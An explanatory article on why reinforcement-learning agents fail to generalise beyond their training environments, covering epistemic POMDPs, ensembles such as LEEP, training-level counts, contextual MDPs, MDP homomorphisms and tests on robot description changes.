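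The map gives the otters' exact location, so the environment is fully observable by the usual definition. The robot's problem is that the training zoos haven't taught it how to read every map. Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an "epistemic POMDP", a partially observable MDP in which the hidden information is something the agent could not learn from its limited training. They construct it as follows:

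1. Begin with a prior *P*(*M*), which says how plausible each possible environment *M* is before training. Here *M* covers every level or zoo, including those outside the training set.
2. Update the prior with the training data *D* to get *P*(*M* | *D*). Several versions of *M* may fit the training levels equally well but disagree about new ones.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one *M* from this distribution and keep it until the episode ends.
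4. Show the agent the current state *s*, but not which *M* it is in.

The expected return on a test is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

where *J<sub>M</sub>*(π) is the expected return of policy π in environment *M*. This equation assumes that the prior is correct, which is hard to check for a video game or a robot. Still, it explains why a policy that is ideal for the training environments can be a poor choice elsewhere. In an ordinary MDP, at least one of the best policies needs neither memory nor randomness. In a POMDP, memory can help, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which *M* the agent is in.

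### The guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues show this with a game in which an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and guesses again for the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total.

Suppose a trained agent gives a new picture a 60% chance of having label A and a 40% chance of label B, and these probabilities are accurate.

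| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess A | 8 |
| Choose A or B with equal probability each time | 1 |
| Choose A 55% of the time and B 45% | 0.98 |
| Guess A, then B if A was wrong | 0.4 |

An agent that always guesses A never succeeds in 40% of cases, and it loses 20 points in each of them. Trying A and then B always succeeds within two guesses. On a training picture whose label the agent knows for certain, all four approaches give that label immediately, so they earn the same training return.

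The 55% and 45% in the third row are the best probabilities for a policy without memory. If the correct label is *y* and the policy guesses it with probability π(*y*), it needs 1/π(*y*) guesses on average, ignoring the time limit. The average number of wrong guesses is therefore

$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1$$

which is smallest when π(*y*) is proportional to the square root of *p*(*y*).

Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN to label 10,000 pictures, with ten possible labels. On new pictures, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. It had no memory and saw the same picture each time, so its fixed rule always gave the same answer. Insufficient exploration can't explain this result, because the training data included an example of every possible guess for every picture. One modified agent guessed at random after its first mistake, and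 another worked through the labels by elimination. All three agents performed equally well in training, but both modified agents did better than DQN on new pictures.

If the agent had only one guess, choosing A would be correct, as in ordinary image classification. The loss is large because the agent can repeat a mistake.

### Repeated mistakes in games

Ghosh's plain-language article about this research, *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (2021), describes the same problem in mazes. An agent that wrongly tries to walk through a wall stays where it is, sees the same maze and tries again. An occasional random move might free it.

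Recent Procgen results fit this account. A PPO network assigns a probability to each action, so a tester can either sample actions from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested the same trained networks both ways on levels not used in training. The table shows average returns for four of the eight games.

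| Game | Random play | Actions drawn from the policy | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, always choosing the most probable action made a fairly good policy do worse than random play. Keshari thinks repeated mistakes may be the reason but did not test this directly. Another possible reason is that several buttons have the same effect, which splits the probability of a good move between them. Adding those probabilities together before choosing didn't raise the scores in Miner or Heist above random play. Training was also fairly short, at 8 million steps, which may have left probability spread more evenly across actions than longer training would.

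Randomness can also do harm, as it does in Fruitbot. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail badly. In a simplified version of their example, an agent makes ten left-or-right choices in a row. The exit is equally likely to be at the end of ten lefts or ten rights, and any other route leads back to the start. An agent that always goes left never gets out in half of the cases. One that chooses at random every time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each attempt. The best policy without memory chooses the first direction at random and then keeps to it, which succeeds on half of its attempts. If it instead takes the opposite direction 10% of the time at each of the other nine choices, its success rate drops to 19%, so the agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain.

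Even a policy that is optimal in almost every possible environment can be a bad choice. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of the environments that fit the training data, but loses 200 points per step in the rest. On average, always taking it loses about 1 point per step, taking it half the time loses half as much, and doing nothing loses no points.

### An ensemble of four policies

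No one can calculate *P*(*M* | *D*) exactly for a game played from screen images. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with a method called LEEP, which trains four PPO policies together. Each policy trains on its own random sample of the training levels, drawn with replacement, so the sample omits some levels and may repeat others. The four policies may learn different actions where the levels leave the right action unclear.

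LEEP combines the four policies by giving each action the highest probability that any of them assigns to it, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if three policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy chooses each direction half the time. A simple average would go left 70% of the time. During training, a penalty discourages each policy from differing too much from the combined one.

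LEEP and PPO agents trained on 200 levels of four Procgen games in which earlier research had found large generalisation gaps. Averaged over five random seeds, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on Bigfish. Its generalisation gap was smaller than PPO's in all four games. LEEP used no more play in total than a single PPO agent.

In Maze, an ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, and averaging the four policies also scored lower than LEEP's way of combining them, so using several networks explains only part of the improvement. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that LEEP is still a crude approximation. Its combined policy has no memory, so it can act randomly when uncertain but can't rule out options as it goes.

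### More training levels

Training on more levels rules out more of the policies that work only by coincidence. Suppose a faulty policy behaves correctly in 99% of levels. The chance that it works in all of 200 randomly drawn levels is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. For 1,000 levels, it is about 0.004%. But a network could learn any of a vast number of faulty policies, so some may work in every level of even a large training set.

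*DiscoGen* (2026) notes, citing Cobbe and colleagues, that generated levels can help agents generalise beyond the levels they trained on. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. The agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels, and some overfitting remained with 16,000. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues found a similar pattern across the Procgen games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels.

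When an agent trains on very few levels, further training can make it worse at new ones. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on only 50 Maze levels, its return on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained, random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. In Keshari's longer Heist run, of 25 million steps on 200 levels, the return on those levels rose to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but the return on new levels didn't improve.

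More training levels help rule out an unintended behaviour only if that behaviour fails in some of them. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, but running to the right worked in every one, so more levels of the same kind would not have helped.

### More exploration within the same levels

An agent can also get more varied experience from the levels it already has. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues use a method called Explore-Go, which begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then tries to earn reward from wherever it is, and learns only from this later part of the episode. In the cross example, it ends up on every arm against every background, so colour no longer predicts the right move. Agents trained this way did much better than ordinary PPO agents when the background colour was new.

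Explore-Go also improved the results of DQN and PPO in the four-room grid, where the team trained agents on 200 environments and tested them on 200 others with new combinations of doorways and goals. An alternative method that explored throughout training tried more combinations of states and actions but scored lower than Explore-Go on the test environments.

This is probably because its value estimates were less accurate. DQN's training targets include an estimate of the next action's value, which may be wrong if the agent has rarely tried that action. Fitting a wrong target can teach the network new false patterns. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't fully separate the effect of accuracy from that of exploration.

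Results in more complex games are mixed. An earlier paper, *Explore-Go* by Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), tested the method on all 16 Procgen games. On new levels, Explore-Go did not differ significantly from PPO in 11 games, and it appeared better in three and slightly worse in two. The team suspected that the method's exploration had not produced varied enough starting points.

### When generalisation is tractable

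Malik and colleagues asked how similar environments must be for a learner to find a policy that works across them without an enormous amount of training. They measured training in queries. In each query, the learner picks a state and an action, and a simulator returns the reward and the next state. Episodes last *H* steps, and their total reward is between 0 and 1.

If the environments are similar enough at every step, the problem is easy. Suppose the reward for any action differs by at most ξ<sub>r</sub> between two environments, and the probability of any set of next states differs by at most ξ<sub>tr</sub>. Then the same policy's returns in the two environments differ by at most

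$$H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$$

If two environments have identical transitions and their rewards differ by at most 0.0001 per step, a policy's returns in the two differ by at most 0.01 over 100 steps. A policy that is good in one is therefore almost as good in the other.

When the differences per step are around 1/*H*, this guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. Malik and colleagues prove that the learner may then need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even under very favourable assumptions:

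- The environments share the same states and actions, and the same deterministic transitions.
- One policy earns the highest possible return from the starting state in every environment.
- The learner can query any state directly, without having to play its way there.
- Each environment is easy to solve separately, using a simple linear policy.

The proof uses a tree of left-or-right choices that has split into many branches by halfway down. In each environment, every one of these branches contains one path that earns the full reward of 1. The shared policy follows the path in the only branch where it is the same in all environments. In the other branches, the rewarded path changes from one environment to the next.

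With 40 steps, there are 2<sup>19</sup>, or 524,288, branches at the halfway point, so each environment has more than half a million equally good solutions. A learner can quickly find a perfect path in any single environment, but solving that environment gives almost no clue as to which path works in all of them, so the one it finds will almost certainly fail in the others. Averaged over all the environments, any path except the shared one earns at most 0.05.

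Malik and colleagues also identify a condition that makes the problem manageable. The shared policy must be nearly optimal from every state, not just from the start. The tree violates this condition because a learner in the wrong branch can still earn the full reward, but only by a different path in each environment. When the condition holds and the environments share deterministic transitions, the learner can build the policy one step at a time. At each step, it estimates how much reward remains after each action, averages the estimates over a sample of environments and picks the action with the highest average. The number of queries then grows only polynomially, even if the rewards for individual actions differ greatly between environments.

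The lower bound concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary games or robot tasks are this hard. The positive result is also narrow, because real environments rarely have identical, deterministic transitions.

### Robustness and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent whose decisions stay close to optimal under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Such a model describes which variables affect which others, and how. The closer the decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model must be.

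The proof derives the model from the agent's choices. As a simple example, suppose an agent earns a point for correctly betting on whether a lamp will be on or off. The lamp is normally on with probability *p*. If someone forces it off with probability *q*, which the agent knows, the lamp is on with probability *p*(1 − *q*), and the agent should switch its bet from "on" to "off" when this falls below one half. If it switches at *q* = 0.375, then *p* must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. An observer can therefore calculate *p* from the agent's choices, even if no one can find that number in its network. With enough different interventions, the same approach can also show how variables affect one another.

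The theorem assumes that the agent has information about each change and that different changes require different decisions. It also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the variables that determine its reward, as in the lamp example. Playing Breakout and controlling a walking robot don't meet this condition, because each action changes the situations that follow.

Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't imply that reward training will produce a causal model. A network can earn a perfect training return by using a shortcut, and coping with a few changes is much weaker evidence than the theorem requires. An agent that fails after a change may have a wrong causal model, but it may also have misread the image or chosen a poor action despite having an accurate model.

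## What counts as the same task

If the training reward leaves behaviour in changed environments open, perhaps an agent that fails there has no defect. The argument for this view runs as follows:

1. Training optimised the policy for one particular MDP.
2. A new colour or a longer leg makes a different MDP.
3. Failing at something outside one's training is not a failure.

Standard definitions partly support it. According to *Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring* (2026), traditional reinforcement learning formalises an agent's task as an MDP, so changing any part of the MDP would change the task. *On generalizability of reinforcement learning*, an online tutorial, describes an agent that trained on a grid with a maze and then did badly on a grid with a moat. According to the tutorial, this is unsurprising because the agent had trained only in a quite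 different environment.

### How far the argument holds

The claim about training applies to an agent that has only played standard Breakout, but not to the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, because they trained on 100,000 levels, each a separate MDP.

Under some definitions, some failures also happen inside the training MDP. Witty and colleagues define an MDP by its states, actions, transitions and rewards, without a starting distribution. Under that definition, starting Amidar with one segment of the board already filled in doesn't change the MDP, because the rules of the game already determine what follows from such a board. Kirk and colleagues include the starting distribution, so the same change creates a new MDP. It would be odd if the choice of definition decided whether the agent's failure was excusable. Witty and colleagues also propose a test that avoids the question. The tester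 lets the agent play, forces a few random actions and then hands back control. If the agent fails from there, it has failed in the MDP it trained on under either definition.

Any change to an environment, however trivial, makes it a different MDP. Raising the value of one brick from 7 points to 7.001 is enough. If a different MDP always meant a different task, a real robot would never perform the same task twice, because every step wears its joints a little.

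*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) describes a simulated robot whose starting pose is random, while everything else is deterministic. The simulator computes the pose from a random seed, so each seed can be treated as a separate MDP with a fixed start. Suppose the robot walks well from the poses it met in training and falls from all others. If different MDPs count as different tasks, the robot has not failed at any task it trained on. Irpan and Song remark that it "may be subjective" whether randomness belongs inside one MDP or separates several. Kirk and colleagues choose not to treat each seed as a separate MDP, because no one can pick the seed in the real world.

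Exact identity is therefore too strict a criterion for "same task". Under it, failures that no user would accept would be excusable, and nearly every success outside the laboratory would count as success at a new task.

The last step of the argument is partly right, since no policy can cope with everything. Kirk and colleagues point out that better generalisation in some settings may mean worse generalisation in others. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) say in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* that zero-shot generalisation from only a few contexts is impossible without enough structure or prior information. Their method assumes that transitions and rewards vary smoothly with the context and that the agent learns the direction in which they vary. So when an agent fails in a changed environment, the training algorithm may still have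 returned the best policy for the MDP it was given.

A policy can be unfit for its use even if the algorithm that produced it worked and the failure was predictable. A bridge designed for still air will predictably fall in a storm, and people would still blame the design. Anyone who defends an agent on these grounds also has to give up most of what they claimed for it. They can no longer say that the agent can play Breakout, only that it scores well in Breakout with the paddle at the height used in training and nothing extra in the background.

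### One MDP or many

The contextual MDP gives a more useful way to describe such variation. With *x* for the state apart from the context, Kirk and colleagues' definition is

$$\mathcal{M} = (X, A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(x \mid c), p(c))$$

*C* is the set of contexts, and *p*(*c*) is the probability of context *c*. A context might be a leg length, a colour scheme or the seed of a game level. *X* is the set of possible states, excluding the context, and *p*(*x* | *c*) is the distribution of starting states in context *c*. The observation function φ produces the observations in *O*. It can depend on the context, as can the reward *R* and the transitions *T*. The actions *A* are the same in every context, and the context stays fixed during an episode. In Procgen, each game is one contextual MDP and each level seed is a context.

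The whole collection is also a single, larger, partially observable MDP. To see this, make the context part of the state, so that a state is a pair (*x*, *c*). An episode starts in this pair with probability *p*(*c*) *p*(*x* | *c*), and the transitions are

$$T\big((x', c') \mid (x, c), a\big) = \begin{cases} T_c(x' \mid x, a) & \text{if } c' = c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *T<sub>c</sub>* stands for the transitions in context *c*. Suppose a walking robot has normal legs in half of its episodes and long legs in the other half. In the larger MDP, the state is the robot's pose together with its leg length. Chance settles the leg length at the start, and nothing the robot does can alter it. If the robot observes its leg length as well as its pose and speed, it faces an ordinary MDP. If it doesn't, it faces a partially observable one.

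"Two MDPs" and "one partially observable MDP" thus describe the same robot, episodes and returns. The number of tasks depends on the description, and researchers choose different ones. *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026) defines a task as a single environment instance with one context. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2022) treats traffic-light control as one task made up of a large family of MDPs. A robot with 50 possible leg lengths has 50 tasks in the first paper's sense and one in the second's.

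Even the rule that a context stays fixed within an episode is a modelling decision. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, describes a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass and another whose battery runs down as it works. Because friction and battery charge change during the episode, the modeller must either treat them as part of the ordinary state or, as Biedenkapp prefers, allow the context to change.

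In contrast, it is a matter of fact which contexts occur in training, which occur in use, and how often. If *J<sub>c</sub>*(π) is the expected return of policy π in context *c*, then

$$\text{expected return in use} = \sum_c p_{\text{use}}(c)\, J_c(\pi)$$

Say an agent trained only on robots with normal legs gets an average reward of 100 on those robots and 20 on robots with long legs. If 30% of its owner's robots have long legs, the average reward across all of them is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, whether or not we call walking on long legs a different task.

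Jayawardana and colleagues show that results from one instance of a task can be misleading about performance across all the instances that matter. They tested six ways of controlling traffic lights at 164 intersections based on Salt Lake City, weighting each intersection by how common its type was. They scored each method by its average delay per vehicle relative to a simple controller with fixed, untuned timings, so lower is better. One reinforcement-learning method, IPPO, had scored 0.84 at a single intersection in the German city of Ingolstadt. Across the 164 intersections it scored 1.7, the worst of the six and worse than the untuned timings. Two methods that involve no learning, fixed timings with some tuning and a rule called max pressure, beat all four reinforcement-learning methods.

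These traffic results come from training a separate model for each intersection, so they concern choosing a method, not transferring a policy. The same thing happened in a small test with a simulated quadcopter, where the algorithms PPO and TRPO did equally well on one obstacle course, but PPO was ahead on another by about three-quarters of the course's length.

### Four criteria and five changes

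If strict identity is too fine a criterion, a coarser one is needed. Researchers tend to hold one part of the problem constant and let the rest vary. The table applies four such criteria to five changes: a Breakout ball in a new colour, a walking robot with a longer leg, a maze with rearranged walls, controls with left and right swapped, and a maze that now rewards reaching a different object.

| Change | Same reward? | Same dynamics? | Same best policy? | Same purpose for the designer? |
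|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoloured ball | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Longer leg | Yes | No | Only if the policy can tell how long the leg is | Yes |
| New maze | Yes | Yes if the walls are part of the state, otherwise no | Only if the policy can see the walls | Yes |
| Reversed controls | Yes | No | Only if the policy can tell that they are reversed | Usually |
| Changed goal | No | Yes | Only if the policy can tell what the goal is | Only if the agent was meant to reach whatever goal it is set |

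Only the recoloured ball passes on every count. That makes failures such as those caused by a new background especially hard to excuse.

*World Action Planner* (2026) uses tasks that share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards. This suits a robot arm that has to do several jobs in one kitchen. It doesn't cover a robot whose leg is made longer, because that changes the dynamics while the reward rule stays the same.

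**Same dynamics.** Witty and colleagues use this criterion. They treat changes to the transition function as a matter for transfer learning, and an unfamiliar board under the old rules as a fair test of whether an agent has mastered its game. Used alone, though, the criterion has the strange result that finding the cheese and avoiding it are the same task in the same maze. Whether the dynamics are the same also depends on how the state is described. If the state includes a map of the walls, the rule that a mouse can't walk through walls holds in every maze, and only the starting state differs. But if the state is just the mouse's position, the same step from the same square can have different results in different mazes, so the dynamics differ.

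Irpan and Song propose that a benchmark for generalisation should have at least one policy that is optimal in all its training and test environments. Supervised learning meets this condition automatically, since a picture of a dog has the same correct label however bright it is. In reinforcement learning, the condition can fail. In many MuJoCo tasks, for example, the robot's observations leave out gravity. The best torque for a given pose is different under weak and strong gravity, so a policy that depends only on the current observation can't be optimal under both.

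Biedenkapp reduces the problem to a context *c* and an action *a* that are each 0 or 1, with a reward of 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. If both contexts are equally likely and the agent can't see which one it is in, its average reward is 0.5 whatever it does. Reversed controls have the same structure. The left button is correct in only one of the two contexts, and the first screen may look identical in both.

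Irpan and Song's remedy is to give the policy all the information it needs to work out the best action, for example by adding the value of gravity to its input. Whether two environments share a best policy then depends on the agent's sensors as well as on the environments, so walking on long legs and walking on normal ones are different tasks for a robot unless it has a gauge that measures its legs.

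The criterion can also be much too broad. No screen from Breakout looks like a screen from Pong, so a single policy can play both games perfectly by responding one way to screens with bricks and another way to screens with two paddles, yet few people would call the games the same task. In ordinary CoinRun levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" also share a best policy, although they are different goals. Irpan and Song offer their principle as a guide to designing benchmarks, and it works better for that purpose than as a definition of a task. A tester can use it to check whether any policy could have passed the test, but the existence of such a policy doesn't guarantee that training will find it, as Irpan and Song stress.

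Having the same purpose is closest to what people ordinarily mean by "the same task". Someone who wants a robot to fetch parcels doesn't think of a slippery floor as a new job. The makers of the Atari games took a similarly broad view and put different versions of a game on the same cartridge. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) lists 72 of these versions for Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. Some versions of Space Invaders have invisible invaders, and in one kind of Breakout the ball breaks straight through the bricks instead of bouncing off. Rusu and colleagues regard all of these as separate environments that keep the main concepts of the basic game.

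A task's purpose is often vague, and sometimes there isn't one. The maze agent's choice between a yellow gem and a red line is one example.

None of the four criteria is correct for every use, but two of them answer questions that the argument from MDP identity runs together. The designer's purpose determines whether a failure matters. Whether the policy had enough information to act well determines whether it could have avoided the failure. Reversed controls may matter a great deal to the person holding the joystick, yet a policy that reacts only to the current screen has no way to handle both versions. (A policy with memory could notice the reversal after a move or two, and MDP isomorphism, a looser kind of identity, treats the two versions as equivalent because they differ only in the labels of the actions.)

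### What a test can show

"The same task" can mean many things, so a claim that an agent generalises is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which contexts were used for training and which for testing.

The mildest test uses new levels from the same generator. If an agent completes 100 randomly drawn levels without a failure, its true failure rate on that generator's levels is probably below 3%, because an agent that failed in 3% of them would complete all 100 only about one time in twenty. The test gives no such assurance for levels from anywhere else. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that doing well on held-out levels of one game doesn't show that a policy can transfer to another game, where the buttons may do different things and the objective may be different.

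When the contexts are numbers, a tester can be more specific. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, a policy trains with either friction or gravity set anywhere from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1.

| Test friction | Test gravity | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | Within the range, paired as in training |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | New combination of values that each occurred separately |
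| 0.2 | 0.5 | Friction beyond the training range |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Both beyond the training range |

Kirk and colleagues expect tests to get harder as more factors appear in new combinations or fall outside the range seen in training. They expect wholly new categories, such as a kind of object that never appeared in training, to be hardest. They see no reason to expect a standard method to handle entirely unseen values correctly. The ants faced this harder kind of test when their limbs, resized by at most 10% in training, were resized by up to 70%.

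Whether a new setting lies "between" or "beyond" the training settings can be unclear, however. Kirk and colleagues also describe new combinations as points within the convex hull of the training settings, which is the area enclosed when straight lines connect the outermost points. But their own example, friction 0.5 with gravity 0.9, falls outside the hull. One edge of the hull runs from friction 0.5 and gravity 1 to friction 1 and gravity 0.5, so friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5 everywhere in the hull. In the example they add up to only 1.4. Friction 0.9 with gravity 0.9 would fall inside. A report that an agent can "interpolate" therefore needs to give the actual settings.

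Changes can interact in games too, as they did for the simulated robots. Rusu and colleagues trained agents on the basic versions of their three Atari games and tested them on the variants without further training. Scores varied widely, and interactions between the modifications explained much of the variation.

### Two agents that look alike

A badly chosen test can hide a large difference between agents. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* with the "pick-up environment", a square room containing one reward. The episode ends when the agent collects the reward. They trained two agents from random starting positions. For agent A the reward could be anywhere in the room, while for agent B it was always in the southern quadrant.

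Suppose a tester who doesn't know this also puts the reward only in the south. Agent A collects it in 98.8% of episodes and agent B in 96.5%, and the tester concludes that both have learned to fetch the reward. Déletang and colleagues then ran each agent for 1,000 episodes, moving the reward around the room before letting the agent act.

| Quadrant with the reward | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
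| South | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| West | 98.8% | 71.1% |
| East | 98.7% | 50.7% |
| North | 98.5% | 23.0% |

Déletang and colleagues note that B does worse the farther the reward is from the south. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because east and west are equally far from the south and B's success differs by 20 points between them. With about 250 episodes per quadrant, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. B has evidently learned something lopsided that tests with the reward in the south can't detect.

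Over four equally likely quadrants, B succeeds about 61% of the time. That average would have shown that something was wrong but not where, because an agent that is mediocre everywhere could have the same average. Déletang and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the environments of interest into parts, estimating the success rate in each, and dividing further where something looks wrong.

Moving the reward to the north of the room leaves the reward rule, the dynamics and the purpose unchanged, and A shows that one policy can handle every quadrant. A defender of B could still say that the room is now a different MDP. Whether B is good enough depends on where the reward will be when someone uses B. If the reward is always in the south, B is about as good as A.

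### Choosing the factors to vary

Déletang and colleagues could expose agent B because they could choose where to put the reward. Many benchmarks don't allow this. In 21 of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed, procedural generation produces at least part of each level from a random seed. When it produces the whole level, the seed determines the layout, objects and scenery together, and researchers can choose only how many seeds to train on. To test an agent only on levels with the reward in the north, they would have to label thousands of generated levels or modify the generator.

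Kirk and colleagues argue that relying on seeds alone holds research back, because a researcher can't tell from a single score on "new levels" which kind of change an agent has trouble with. They want environments with controllable factors of variation, which are settings such as friction, colour or the number of enemies that a researcher can fix individually. The CoinRun experiments support this view, since testing on new seeds alone would never have revealed that agents ran past the coin.

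With controllable factors, researchers test only the changes they have thought of, and may pick ones that suit their method. Rusu and colleagues used the Atari designers' own variants partly to avoid that bias. Generated levels can contain awkward arrangements that nobody would have planned. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend combining generation with controllable factors. In Obstacle Tower, for example, a generator builds the floors while the researcher controls how they look. MiniHack, based on the dungeon game NetHack, lets researchers specify as much of a level as they like and generates the rest.

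## Measuring how far apart two tasks are

Reversed controls and a recoloured ball each produce a new MDP, yet a player who knew about the change could score as well as before. Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, give a definition that covers such cases. It matches the states and actions of one MDP, *M*, with those of another, *M*′. A rule *f* assigns each state *s* a counterpart *f*(*s*), and for each state a rule *g<sub>s</sub>* assigns each action a counterpart *g<sub>s</sub>*(*a*). Every state and action of *M*′ must be the counterpart of something in *M*. The match is a homomorphism if

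$$R'(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a)$$

$$T'\big(f(s') \mid f(s), g_s(a)\big) = \sum_{s'' :\, f(s'') = f(s')} T(s'' \mid s, a)$$

In words, matched actions earn the same reward and lead to matched states with the same probabilities. The sum is needed because several states of *M* may share one counterpart. If *f* and every *g<sub>s</sub>* are one-to-one, the match is an isomorphism, and the two MDPs differ only in their labels.

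Ravindran and Barto give the example of a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal, with the goal on that diagonal. Going east from a square on one side is equivalent to going north from its mirror image. Folding the grid along the diagonal gives a smaller MDP whose solution also solves the full grid. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a standard MDP, which lists every state separately, treats such states as unrelated. The symmetry can also be hard to find. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran prove in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* that finding it is as hard as checking whether two graphs are identical apart from the names of their nodes.

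### Why recolouring leaves the best return unchanged

A homomorphism preserves the best achievable return. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof that works backwards from the end of a task. With one step left, matched actions have equal value because they earn equal rewards. If matched states have equal value with *n* steps left, then matched actions have equal value with *n* + 1 steps left, because they earn the same reward and lead with the same probabilities to states of equal value. The paper extends the result to continuous states and actions, such as a robot's joint angles and torques.

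Suppose a game's screen shows everything that matters, and someone repaints its red ball blue. Then *f* maps each original screen to its repainted version, and the actions keep their labels. As long as no two screens become identical, *f* is one-to-one and the best return stays the same. If the ball is instead painted the colour of the background, screens that differ only in the ball's position become identical, and the best return may fall.

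The proof also shows how to play the new game with the old policy π:

$$\pi'\big(g_s(a) \mid f(s)\big) = \pi(a \mid s)$$

For the repainted ball, this means changing blue back to red in the image and then using the old policy to choose an action. Gamrian and Goldberg's image translator did roughly this when it raised a Breakout agent's score from 3 points to over 300. Without a translator, a frozen network receives the image with the blue ball, and it may not compute the good policy that the theorem guarantees exists for the new game.

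Relabelling can sometimes undo even a change of physics, because *g<sub>s</sub>* may differ from state to state. Take the 1-metre rod with a 1 kg weight on top and damping of 1. For small leans, a motor torque of *u* on that rod has the same effect as a torque of

$$1.21\,u - 1.08\,\theta + 0.21\,\dot{\theta}$$

on a 1.1-metre rod. If the motor has no torque limit and the reward ignores torque, the two rods are isomorphic. This conversion raises the gain of the controller that failed on the longer rod from 10.3 to about 11.4, enough to keep the rod upright. A walking robot seldom allows such an exact match, since its motors have limits, large torques cost reward, and six motors can't directly control the torso's position as well as the joints.

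### One robot, many descriptions

A file that describes a robot contains some arbitrary choices. For each hinge, an engineer has to decide which direction of rotation counts as positive and which pose counts as zero, and the parts have to appear in some order. In *GaugeBench*, Malladi, Sangwan and colleagues (2026), in *The Robot Is Not Its Description*, changed only these choices. Leaving aside the order of parts, each joint's angle *q*, speed and torque τ convert as

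$$q' = \sigma (q - q_0), \qquad \dot{q}' = \sigma \dot{q}, \qquad \tau' = \sigma \tau$$

where σ is 1 or −1 and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the new zero. For example, if a new file reverses a knee's axis and puts its zero at 0.2 radians, a knee bent by 0.5 radians reads −0.3, and a torque formerly written as 1 becomes −1.

The main tests used MetaMorph, a network that controls robots of many shapes and receives a description of the robot along with its joint readings. Malladi and colleagues trained three policies on 100 simulated robots, for about 100 million steps each, to move forward over flat ground. They then tested the frozen policies on 80 of these robots, each under ten new descriptions. Before scoring a description, they checked numerically that the robot moved the same way under matching commands.

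The policies scored an average of 4030.6 on the 80 robots under their original descriptions and 51.6 on the same robots under new descriptions. They scored 1489.6 on 98 robots they had never trained on. Changing a familiar robot's description therefore lowered the score more than replacing the robot with a new one. Depending on the policy, between 9 and 16 of the 80 robots did worse under the new descriptions than they would have with their motors switched off.

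The comparison depends on the size of each change. The new robots came from the same generator as the training robots, while the new descriptions reversed nearly half of the joints on average. Robots less like the training ones, or descriptions with only one joint reversed, might have changed the ranking. Still, performance collapsed under the new descriptions even though the robots and their surroundings had not changed.

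### Reversed axes did most of the damage

Malladi and colleagues changed the three conventions one at a time to separate their effects. The share retained is the policy's return as a percentage of its original return, after subtracting the same robot's no-torque score from both.

| Change to the description | Mean return | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4030.6 | 100% |
| Joint zeros moved | 3939.2 | 97.7% |
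| Parts reordered | 1445.9 | 35.8% |
| Joint axes reversed | 146.6 | 3.6% |
| All three | 78.0 | 1.9% |

(The last row differs from the main result of 51.6 because this test used newly drawn descriptions.)

Moving the zeros shifted the angles by about 15 degrees on average and did little harm. Reversing axes was almost as bad as making all three changes together, perhaps because it can reverse the policy's actions. For example, if a policy sets the knee's torque to five times the hip's angle, a hip angle of 0.2 radians gives a torque of 1. If a new description reverses only the hip's axis, the hip angle in the same pose becomes −0.2, so the policy sets the torque to −1 and the knee turns the wrong way.

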